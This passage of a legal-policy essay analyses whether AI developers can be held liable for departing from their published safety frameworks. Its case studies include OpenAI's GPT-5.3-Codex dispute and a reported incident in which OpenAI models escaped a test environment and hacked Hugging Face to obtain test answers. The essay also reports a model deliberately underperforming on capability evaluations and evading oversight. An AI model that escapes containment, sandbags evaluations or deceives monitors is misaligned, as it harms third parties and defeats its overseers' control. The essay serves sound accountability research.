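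A promise like that is harder to abandon than a framework. OpenAI made it to a named official, who gave up his chance to oppose the restructuring in return, so he would not need to show that the promise misled any consumer. OpenAI also cannot change it on its own by posting a new version.

Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that California Attorney General Bonta opened an inquiry after the Hugging Face attack and sued on 16 November. He based the suit on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, not on the 2025 agreement. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It alleges that OpenAI in fact "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued its experiments despite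 evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

Bonta does not name the Preparedness Framework in that introduction, and the word "internal" matters because OpenAI would not break a promise to the public by breaking a policy it never published. The deception claim has to rest on the public assurances, but the internal policies can help to show that those assurances were untrue.

The escape alone does not prove that OpenAI lied about security, because real security measures can fail. Bonta's allegation about monitoring is stronger. He says that OpenAI for weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If he can prove that, "robust" was a poor description of OpenAI's monitoring.

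Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state wants an order to change OpenAI's practices, restitution, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant. A much larger sum would have to come from counting the misleading statements as violations, or from the profits Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up.

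OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That would be a reasonable start to a defence against negligence, but it doesn't answer the deception claim, because a company that misleads its customers is not excused by other companies misleading theirs.

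### What investors can claim

Investors who bought shares in reliance on a safety promise may have a better claim than users, because they can usually show how much money they lost. But a claim under the general federal rule against securities fraud is harder to prove than one under consumer law. The investors must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, that they relied on it, and that their shares fell because the truth came out.

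Courts dismiss many of these claims because the statement was *puffery*, meaning praise so vague that no sensible investor would rely on it. "Safety is core to our mission" is probably puffery, while "We did not release this model until outside experts had tested it" is a factual claim that somebody can check.

The best-known recent case about this distinction involves SolarWinds, a network software company. In 2020 it became public that hackers, widely believed to be working for Russia, had used the company's software updates to get into its customers' systems. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of security in 2023. In July 2024 Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, dismissed most of the case, including claims based on press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which SolarWinds had boasted of its commitment to security. He found those statements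 too general to support the claims.

The judge let the SEC continue with its fraud claims over a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds's website. The statement said that the company enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to what their jobs required, and the SEC alleged that it did neither. SolarWinds had written the page mainly for customers, but investors could read it too. The judge thought the gap between the statement and the alleged practice was wide enough for a trial.

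The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before trial, and said that its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The ruling therefore shows only that one judge thought such a claim could go forward. Still, a safety framework is a lot like that Security Statement. Both are company web pages, written largely for other audiences, that mix specific claims about internal practice with broad commitments.

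Anthropic's listing in November 2026 exposed it to a stricter rule. A company files a registration statement when it first sells shares to the public, and section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue over a material falsehood in that statement without proving that the company knew it was false. Suppose a developer says there that it followed its safety framework for every release, and its managers believe this, but one team skipped a test. An investor who bought shares at $100 and still holds them at $80 could claim up to $20 a share, unless the company proves that the price fell for some other reason. Congress also excluded initial public offerings from the rule that protects many company forecasts accompanied by suitable warnings, though courts still give such warnings some weight.

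Anthropic warned investors in its amended registration statement of 10 November, which the nonprofits quote, that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover. Such a warning helps a company if the disaster comes later, but much less if the company describes as a mere possibility something that has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook for warning that outsiders *might* misuse people's data when, they alleged, it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had done so. A developer should therefore be careful about warning that its safeguards "may not always operate as intended" if it has a record of occasions when they did not.

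Securities law protects investors, not the public that a safety framework is meant to protect. In the earlier example, skipping the $2 million safeguard meant an expected loss of $10 million from a disaster. Even if the company had to pay for all of the harm, that loss would be too small to move the share price of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A court might well find the departure immaterial to investors, even though it would matter to the people who would die in the disaster.

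### Hardly anyone reads these documents

A developer accused of deceiving the public could point out that very few of its customers have opened its safety framework. That will defeat many private suits, since a plaintiff who never saw a promise did not rely on it. The argument works less well against a public enforcer. The FTC has brought deception cases over privacy policies, which hardly anyone reads either. Developers also repeat the important claims in launch announcements and sales documents, which large business customers do read before they buy.

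A more troublesome version of the objection is that the promise may not be material to users. A person who uses a chatbot to plan dinners may not care whether the developer tested it for help with bioweapons, since the test doesn't improve the dinner plans. But people do care how companies treat others. Nike's customers, for example, could care what its factories paid even though the wages made no difference to the shoes. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the Supreme Court of California let people sue over working locks wrongly labelled "Made in U.S.A.", because some buyers care where a product comes from and pay accordingly. Preferring a developer that tests for help with bioweapons seems at least as sensible. An enforcer could use surveys to show that buyers care, or the developer's own marketing, since companies usually advertise qualities they think customers want.

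Materiality also protects developers whose departures do no harm. The developer that replaced its promised filter with a better one now has an inaccurate framework, but few customers would have gone elsewhere if they had known.

### The right to amend

Developers reserve the right to change their frameworks, so readers should know that today's promise may be gone next year. But a reasonable reader would not conclude that a developer is free to ignore the version still on its website.

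The FTC brought a similar case in 2004. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, promised in its privacy policy not to rent customers' information to other companies. It began renting the information anyway, and only later revised the policy to allow it. The FTC alleged that the original promise had been false, and that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. It also alleged that Gateway had not told customers about the change as it had promised. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had made from renting the information.

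Amending the framework after a departure does not cure the departure, but amending it beforehand usually does, at least for new customers. Existing customers may have a complaint if they signed a long contract because of the old framework and the developer changed it without telling them, but that complaint is closer to unfairness than to deception. Gateway's customers could not take back information they had already handed over, whereas most users of an AI model can cancel.

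### Promises about the future

A framework mostly describes what the developer will do, and a statement about the future can't be false in the way that "we ran this test" can. If OpenAI promises to halt development at a certain threshold and then does not, it may have meant the promise at the time. To prove ordinary fraud, a plaintiff must show that the company never intended to keep the promise, not just that it broke it.

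Consumer law is stricter, because a company that leaves a promise on its website is still making it. A developer might sincerely write in January that it will test every new model, then decide in June to stop but leave the page up. From then on, the page misleads readers about the developer's intentions, and the developer's earlier sincerity is no defence.

This view helps only if the promise was definite enough to be false. It is hard to prove that a developer has stopped "aiming" to test its models, or that safeguards did not "sufficiently" reduce a risk when the developer never defined sufficiency. An enforcer would do best to ignore most of the framework and look for statements about events that can be checked, such as whether an outside tester received the model before its release. The best place to find them may be the reports that developers publish alongside their models. Those reports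 describe what developers have already done, so developers cannot excuse an inaccuracy as a change of plan.

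## Can a departure be established? Wording, versions and facts in the disputes so far

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, along with a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what protections it added. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of departing from its Preparedness Framework and so violating SB 53, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI denied this, and both sides relied on the framework and the system card.

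All four views of what a departure proves take it for granted that there was one. To show that, an accuser has to answer six questions:

1. Which document governs?
2. Which version was in force that day?
3. What triggers the duty, and did it happen?
4. What does the duty require?
5. What did the developer do?
6. Did an exception apply?

The developer needs to win on only one of them.

### Which document OpenAI had to follow in February

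The Midas Project based its charge on the Preparedness Framework. SB 53's duty to comply covers only the frontier AI framework that a developer publishes under the statute, so the charge can succeed only if the Preparedness Framework was that document.

OpenAI now states in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (FGF) that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of California's law. But it published that document on 28 May, nearly four months after it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so the document cannot have governed the release.

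It is unclear which document was OpenAI's compliance framework under SB 53. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", but the answer Nolan quotes does not name the framework. Anthropic, by contrast, announced before the law took effect which of its two documents was its compliance framework and which was voluntary. There is no clear public record of OpenAI making a similar statement before May.

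The gap probably helps OpenAI less than it seems to. SB 53 had required large developers to publish a framework since 1 January, and the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate. If OpenAI denied that this was the statutory document, it would have to identify another or admit that it had none, which would also be a violation. An investigator could resolve the question with a single letter to OpenAI.

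It is easier to establish which version applied. OpenAI dated version 2 of its Preparedness Framework 15 April 2025, and in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) it promised to make the framework's meaning "more explicit in future versions", so the April text still applied on the day of the release. OpenAI presented its explanation as what it had always meant, though it could have called it an amendment and used the 30 days that SB 53 allows for publishing one. Calling it an amendment would have come close to admitting that the old text required more.

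### What triggered the duty

OpenAI's framework lists each capability threshold in a table, with the risk in one column and the safeguards in the next. The entry for the High cybersecurity threshold requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". These guard against the model itself sabotaging research or evading OpenAI's monitoring while staff are using it.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out because the model was the first to meet the pass marks on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. In the test that used attacks on simulated networks, it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. Sam Altman expressed less doubt, writing that it was the first model that "hits 'high'", Fortune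 (2026) reported.

OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards". It did not argue, as a developer might, that a precautionary label fails to trigger duties meant for a proven ability.

OpenAI has not defined "large-scale internal deployment", but its staff clearly used the model. According to The Decoder, the team used early versions to find bugs during training, manage deployment and evaluate results. OpenAI also monitored all internal use of its Codex models that went through its standard tools, which suggests that such use was extensive. Its public defence did not depend on denying this internal use.

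OpenAI's defence relied on a further condition, long-range autonomy, which is roughly the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction. In a system card note, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Readers might think that any High model needed the misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use, but OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models with High cybersecurity ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

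The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model with long-range autonomy that could also bypass technical safeguards might compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. The safeguards column has no such condition.

OpenAI's reading is stronger than its critics allowed. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so it is reasonable to connect each safeguard to a risk in the column beside it. If only a highly autonomous model creates the risk, a less autonomous model does not need the safeguard.

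The critics can answer that OpenAI knew how to write a condition, since it limited this safeguard to "large-scale" deployment, but did not add one about autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

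Another passage, more awkward for OpenAI than the table, lists the arguments it might use to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. The first is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. Low autonomy is therefore a way to meet the requirement, but in February OpenAI used it as a reason why the requirement never applied. The difference matters because OpenAI makes such arguments in a Safeguards Report, where it has to set out the evidence, state the remaining risk and submit both to its Safety Advisory Group. If the requirement never applied, OpenAI did not have to write the report.

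In a separate table, in the row for long-range autonomy, OpenAI writes that it will require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High ability in *any* tracked category. Read literally, that covers GPT-5.3-Codex whatever its autonomy. But it also covers every model that OpenAI had treated as High in biology since July 2025, and the main table requires no misalignment safeguards for those models. OpenAI could fairly say that the line, given its row, describes its response to models that have long-range autonomy.

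On the wording alone, the critics have the better case, mainly because of the list of arguments. But their case is not strong enough to make OpenAI's reading look like bad faith.

### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

If OpenAI's reading is right, the dispute depends on whether the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines this as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions "sufficient to realize a 'High' threat model", such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A model that can work on ordinary software all night does not necessarily meet this demanding definition.

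OpenAI told Fortune that the model "did not demonstrate" this ability on proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. A proxy evaluation tests something easier to measure that should go along with the ability. OpenAI's example is TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. In the system card, OpenAI admitted that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy itself.

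The other evidence is mixed. In the same card, OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) advertised the model's capacity for "long-running tasks". The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

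On the other side, the security firm Irregular tested the model on multi-stage attack scenarios with realistic constraints, and the model solved none. This is good evidence for OpenAI, since those scenarios resemble the definition much more closely than ordinary coding tasks. But Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities. Apollo also warned that the model's growing skill at sabotage might weaken safety arguments that depend on what a model cannot do.

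OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that ability out. It was also uncertain about long-range autonomy, but treated it as absent because its tests had not found it.

Suppose that before testing, experts thought there was a 30% chance that the model had long-range autonomy. Suppose also that the proxy tests detect 60% of the models that have it and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to

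(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%

A court would not find that the model probably had the ability, but an engineer might well prepare for the possibility, as OpenAI did for cybersecurity.

The burden of proof could therefore decide the case, because with tests this weak, whichever side bears it will probably lose. The state would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy if that autonomy is part of what triggers the duty. If a lack of it is instead an exception to a general duty, OpenAI would normally have to prove the lack.

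### What OpenAI did

On the critics' reading, much of the proof against OpenAI comes from its own system card. OpenAI wrote there that it monitored its internal models asynchronously, checking their actions only afterwards, so the monitoring did not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". It still thought the monitoring gave some evidence that the model was unlikely to be misaligned.

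Monitoring is only one of the protections that OpenAI may rely on under its framework. The company may also argue, for instance, that a model reliably follows instructions or has no access to anything it could use to cause harm. An investigator would ask for the misalignment Safeguards Report. If there is none, and the critics are right about the wording, OpenAI departed from its framework.

A departure is much harder to find in OpenAI's safeguards against *misuse*, although OpenAI published far more about them. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past a monitor that blocks dangerous requests, and found six methods that worked consistently. The UK's AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. OpenAI concluded that the six methods were no reason to delay the release, partly because anyone who used one would still face its other safeguards, and judged that it had sufficiently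 minimised the risk. OpenAI never attached a number to "sufficiently", so a critic who finds that judgement lenient cannot show that the company broke its rule.

OpenAI did not invoke the clause that allows it to relax its safeguards when a competitor has released a comparably dangerous system, and SB 53 has no good-faith exception to the duty to comply. OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in the system card on the day of the release, which makes a charge of deception harder to prove but does not excuse a failure to comply. Calvin's complaint was that OpenAI should have updated its framework before the release. If OpenAI had published the same explanation a day earlier, as an amendment to the framework with a stated reason, critics would have had to attack the policy instead of the company's compliance with it.

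A representative of the California Attorney General told Fortune that the office could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### Hugging Face and the "Critical" threshold

The wording of the framework came up again in July 2026, with higher stakes. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agent ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. During an internal test of their hacking ability, the models had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

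Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that several experts thought the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, at which the company had pledged to halt development. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that "a plain reading" would put them there. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

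The wording gives OpenAI some room to argue that its models did not reach the threshold. A model meets the first version if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Johnston himself pointed out that the flaws in this case might not have been severe enough, and one break-in does not show that a model could do the same to many critical systems. The second version, which fits the case better, covers a model that devises and carries out a novel attack strategy against a hardened target when given "only a high level desired goal". The models seem to have chosen the attack themselves, but someone would need to see the technical records to judge whether the strategy was novel and how well defended Hugging Face was.

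OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models met the threshold. It called the incident "unprecedented" and said that it was working with outside advisers on a review overseen by its board's safety committee, and that it would publish a technical report.

Even if the models were Critical, it is unclear when OpenAI's duty to halt began. The halt could start when a model *has* the ability or when OpenAI *decides* that it has. On the first reading, a company can depart from its framework without knowing it. On the second, it can postpone the duty by taking its time over the review. The second fits better with the framework's process of internal review. But it would be strange to give a company an advantage for investigating slowly after its models had attacked a real target. A sensible compromise would start the duty when the company had good reason to believe that the model was Critical, and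 by that standard OpenAI was in difficulty from 21 July at the latest. (It announced a partial pause on its Astra model in August.)

By July the governing document had also changed. OpenAI had designated the Frontier Governance Framework under SB 53. That document repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, as the third of its "tiers" for cyber risk, but leaves out the pledge to halt. A failure to halt would therefore depart from the Preparedness Framework without necessarily violating SB 53. The state could argue that the two documents are really one, because OpenAI wrote that they "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the older document for details of how it governs deployment. That is probably not enough to make the omitted pledge part of the Frontier Governance Framework.

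The incident also weakened the defence OpenAI had used in February. The models reportedly operated on their own for days, and OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. "So where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company admitted its part in the attack, described a model trained for long-running tasks that had failed in ways existing tests had not caught. OpenAI had paused access to the model, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access.

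OpenAI could still argue that it used the model only in a "limited" way, or that a test is not a deployment. The dispute would then be about scale instead of autonomy, and OpenAI has not defined either term.

### A dishonesty limit at xAI and an update at Google

Numerical limits should make a departure easier to prove. According to Gallagher, the framework xAI published in August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

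xAI's answer was that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be *more* dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do. That is a good argument for having the limit, but it does not prove that xAI's text covered coding models. The accusation depends on the scope clause. If the limit applied to every model that xAI deployed, with no exception for specialised ones, this is the plainest departure of the four, since nobody disputes the score.

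There is also some doubt about what the limit required. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that xAI had not specified a response to a crossed threshold. If that is right, xAI could exceed its limit without breaking a rule. SB 53 was not yet in force, so any promise xAI broke was voluntary. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, was just under the limit at 49%.

The dispute at Google is about whether a product was new. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised in its Frontier Safety Framework to run new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

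When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

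The scores do not show whether the underlying model changed, because a mode that thinks for longer can do better with the same model. But the promise, as Gallagher quotes it, concerns performance and not model names, and a jump from 31% to 85% looks material on almost any reading, even if the comparison is slightly unfair. So Google probably had to run new evaluations. It says it ran them, and if so, it kept this promise, unless it had also promised to publish the results.

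SB 53 may have required more than the framework did. According to Mintz (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the report came a week late.

These accounts of xAI and Google come from the organisation that made the accusations, and a neutral reader might interpret the companies' own documents differently.

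### An attack that OpenAI may not have had to report

The state may not automatically get the facts after an incident like the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to tell the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* points out that the public learned of OpenAI's part in the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

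Officials could reach that conclusion under the statute, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. For example, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody.

The fourth kind needs no injury, but it has several other requirements, which *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines. The model must have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round its controls or monitoring. These models may have done so, or they may simply have used every available means to finish the task. When the paper was written, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. That requirement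 seems satisfied, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company.

The last requirement, that the incident show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena think a break-in that cost little money and hurt no one falls far short of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it.

That conclusion is open to question. OpenAI's Critical threshold exists because a model that can attack well-defended systems by itself could cause a catastrophe. If the experts who spoke to Fortune were right that these models had reached that threshold, it is hard to see why the attack did not show an increased risk. Whether OpenAI had to file a report may therefore depend on how it classified the models, which it had not yet announced.

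Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that a regulator often needs a report to tell whether a model deceived anyone or how much risk an incident revealed, so it makes little sense to require one only once those things are known. The report would give the regulator little information anyway, since existing state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. To judge whether OpenAI had departed from its framework, the state would need to know when OpenAI noticed the attack, whether there had been earlier warnings, and what the company did next.

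In August OpenAI said that SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

### Who can find out what happened

Employees are best placed to spot a departure. OpenAI allows any employee to ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, and to report suspected violations internally. Even an engineer with no safety role could therefore notice a departure. But SB 53 protects only safety staff from retaliation, so if she reported it, she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of a statute.

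System cards are public, but companies decide what goes into them. The Midas Project could make its case about GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed the weakness in its monitoring. A company that disclosed less would have been harder to accuse. OpenAI also describes the safeguards section as a public summary of a longer internal report, which it keeps private partly because the details could help attackers.

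Under SB 53, large developers must by default send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A summary from early 2026 might show what OpenAI thought about GPT-5.3-Codex at the time. But the developer writes the summary, the law exempts it from public-records requests, and it goes to the Office of Emergency Services rather than the Attorney General, who brings the cases.

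Outside assessors can investigate more deeply if a company gives them access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. METR also stated whether the companies had removed anything important from the published version, so readers know how far to trust it. The assessment began on 16 February, eleven days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. But it was a voluntary pilot, and it assessed the risk of misalignment rather than whether each company had kept its promises. Illinois will require audits that check this, starting in 2028.

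### Who should settle an ambiguity, and against whom

Some of these disputes would end if the right person saw the right record.

| Dispute | Main point in doubt | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Whether the duty depended on long-range autonomy | The Safety Advisory Group's written reasons, and any misalignment Safeguards Report |
| Hugging Face | Whether the models were Critical, and when OpenAI had reason to think so | Technical records of the attack and OpenAI's internal assessment of it |
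| Grok Code Fast 1 | Whether the limit covered coding models | The scope clause in xAI's August 2025 text |
| Deep Think | Which model it ran on, and what Google tested | Dated evaluation results |

The records for GPT-5.3-Codex probably exist, because OpenAI promises in its framework to document the group's decisions and reasoning. They would show whether anyone at OpenAI had applied the autonomy condition before the release or thought of it only when the model turned out to be High. They would therefore reveal whether OpenAI's reading was sincere, but would not prove that it was correct, since outsiders could see only the published words.

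Somebody other than the developer has to decide what those words meant. OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group the final say in "cases of ambiguity about whether a model is covered", which is reasonable within a company but does not bind anyone else. Under SB 53, the Attorney General decides whether to sue, and then a court decides. Nobody independent rules on the question before a release, when the answer would be most useful.

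Under section 1654 of California's Civil Code, if a contract is still uncertain after a court has applied the other rules of interpretation, the court reads it against the party that caused the uncertainty. A safety framework is not a contract, but the reason for the rule applies at least as strongly because the developer, unlike the public, writes the framework, knows what it meant and can correct the text at any time.

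The opposing principle is that the state should not punish people under rules they could not have understood. It protects citizens from badly written statutes, but it is much less persuasive when a company asks for the benefit of the doubt about a sentence it wrote itself. Still, a court should not adopt the harshest meaning a critic can extract from a long document. It should ask what an informed outsider would have understood at the time, and interpret the wording against the developer only if real doubt remains.

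Ambiguous wording should be interpreted in a developer's favor if the developer published its interpretation before acting, because outsiders then had time to object. OpenAI published its interpretation on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, after its staff had already been using the model, so under this rule the ambiguity would count against it. But the fine should be small, because OpenAI's interpretation was reasonable and it disclosed the problem itself.

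## Does legal exposure lead developers to weaken or blur their frameworks?

A developer punished for departing from a commitment in its framework can avoid being punished again by deleting the commitment. It could also replace firm commitments with vague ones before anyone accuses it of a departure. If most developers react this way, punishing departures will make frameworks weaker or vaguer.

Developers have weakened several important promises since 2024, but the timing and their stated reasons suggest that they were mostly responding to competition and reconsidering what they had promised. Legal caution is easier to see in the separate documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote to comply with California law.

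### What a strict promise costs

Suppose a developer is choosing between a strict promise ("outside experts will test every new model") and a vague one ("we may seek outside input where appropriate"). The strict promise will impress customers, recruits and lawmakers more, but the developer might later break it. If the developer cares only about its own interests, the strict promise is worth making when

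G > p × q × C

where G is the dollar value of the extra reputation, p is the chance that the developer departs from the promise, q is the chance that it gets caught if it does, and C is what getting caught costs.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.3 and q is 0.5. If the only consequence is SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, the strict promise has an expected legal cost of $150,000. A large developer could earn that back from a single customer who liked the promise. If customers and investors could bring claims worth $500 million, the expected cost would be $75 million, and the developer's lawyers would have good reason to review the draft closely.

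Both results are probably too high. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected cost falls to $30,000 for the fine and $15 million for the private claims. Private claimants must also prove a loss, which most departures will not cause. If only one in ten detected departures caused a loss, the expected cost of private claims would fall to $1.5 million.

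The fine alone therefore gives developers little reason to weaken a framework. Private claims could give them a strong reason, but mainly to weaken promises whose breach might cost somebody a lot of money.

A developer can also respond to a bigger penalty by keeping its promises. Suppose it is considering two promises, one to run a test that costs $5 million and one to pause development at a dangerous threshold, which would cost $1 billion. Each promise is worth $20 million in reputation, and the developer has a 50% chance of getting caught if it breaks either.

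| Cost of getting caught | The $5 million test | The $1 billion pause |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | Promises it, then skips it | Promises it, then does not pause |
| $500 million in claims | Promises it and runs it | Does not promise it |

If the developer risks only the fine, breaking a promise has an expected cost of $500,000, which is less than the cost of running the test or pausing. If $500 million is at stake, the expected cost rises to $250 million, so the developer runs the test and leaves the pause out of its framework. The framework is shorter, but the public gains a real test and loses only a promise to pause that the developer would have broken.

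Real developers are less cynical than this, and they don't know in advance what a promise will require of them. One that saw a 10% chance of having to pause for a year might drop the promise as a precaution, even though it would most likely never have had to pause. The public would then lose a promise that had real value.

A developer can also keep a demanding promise in its framework but conclude that its model has not reached the threshold that triggers it. Outsiders would see an intact framework and no departure from it. This may be the most dangerous response to legal pressure, because it distorts the measurement of risk as well as undermining the promise.

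### Separate documents for the law

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would formalise practices it already followed, and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. But in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Anthropic said the older policy would remain voluntary and describe what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond legal requirements.

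Anthropic's compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than its current voluntary policy. The framework lists cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. GovAI noted that in February 2026 Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks, and references to cyber operations, from the voluntary policy. SB 53 names all of these dangers, which may be why the compliance framework still includes the ones Anthropic dropped from the voluntary policy.

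If Gallagher is right, however, Anthropic put its firmest promises on safeguards in its voluntary policy, which SB 53 does not enforce. Gallagher says the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The voluntary policy in force that December still included the promise to pause. Anthropic dropped that promise in February, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still committed it to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, including the classifiers that block dangerous requests.

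OpenAI's pair of documents follows much the same pattern.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Size of harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |
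| Most dangerous level of cyber ability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No pledge to halt; no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own, on conditions | No such clause |

The Frontier Governance Framework is stricter in some respects. It applies at a far lower threshold of harm, and it does not expressly permit OpenAI to relax its safeguards because a rival has done so. OpenAI also wrote that a model *may* be approved for continued development where the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that a model with unacceptable risk may not be. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so a prosecutor could use that sentence against it much less easily than a promise to halt.

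The wider coverage is also thin in places. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and defines no levels of danger for it.

OpenAI describes this framework as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements", and its legal department oversees the updates. Lawyers very likely played a part in leaving out the pledge to stop developing a leading model. That pledge is among the most expensive promises OpenAI has made, and it appears only in the document where breaking it carries no SB 53 fine. This is the best evidence that legal exposure affects what developers write.

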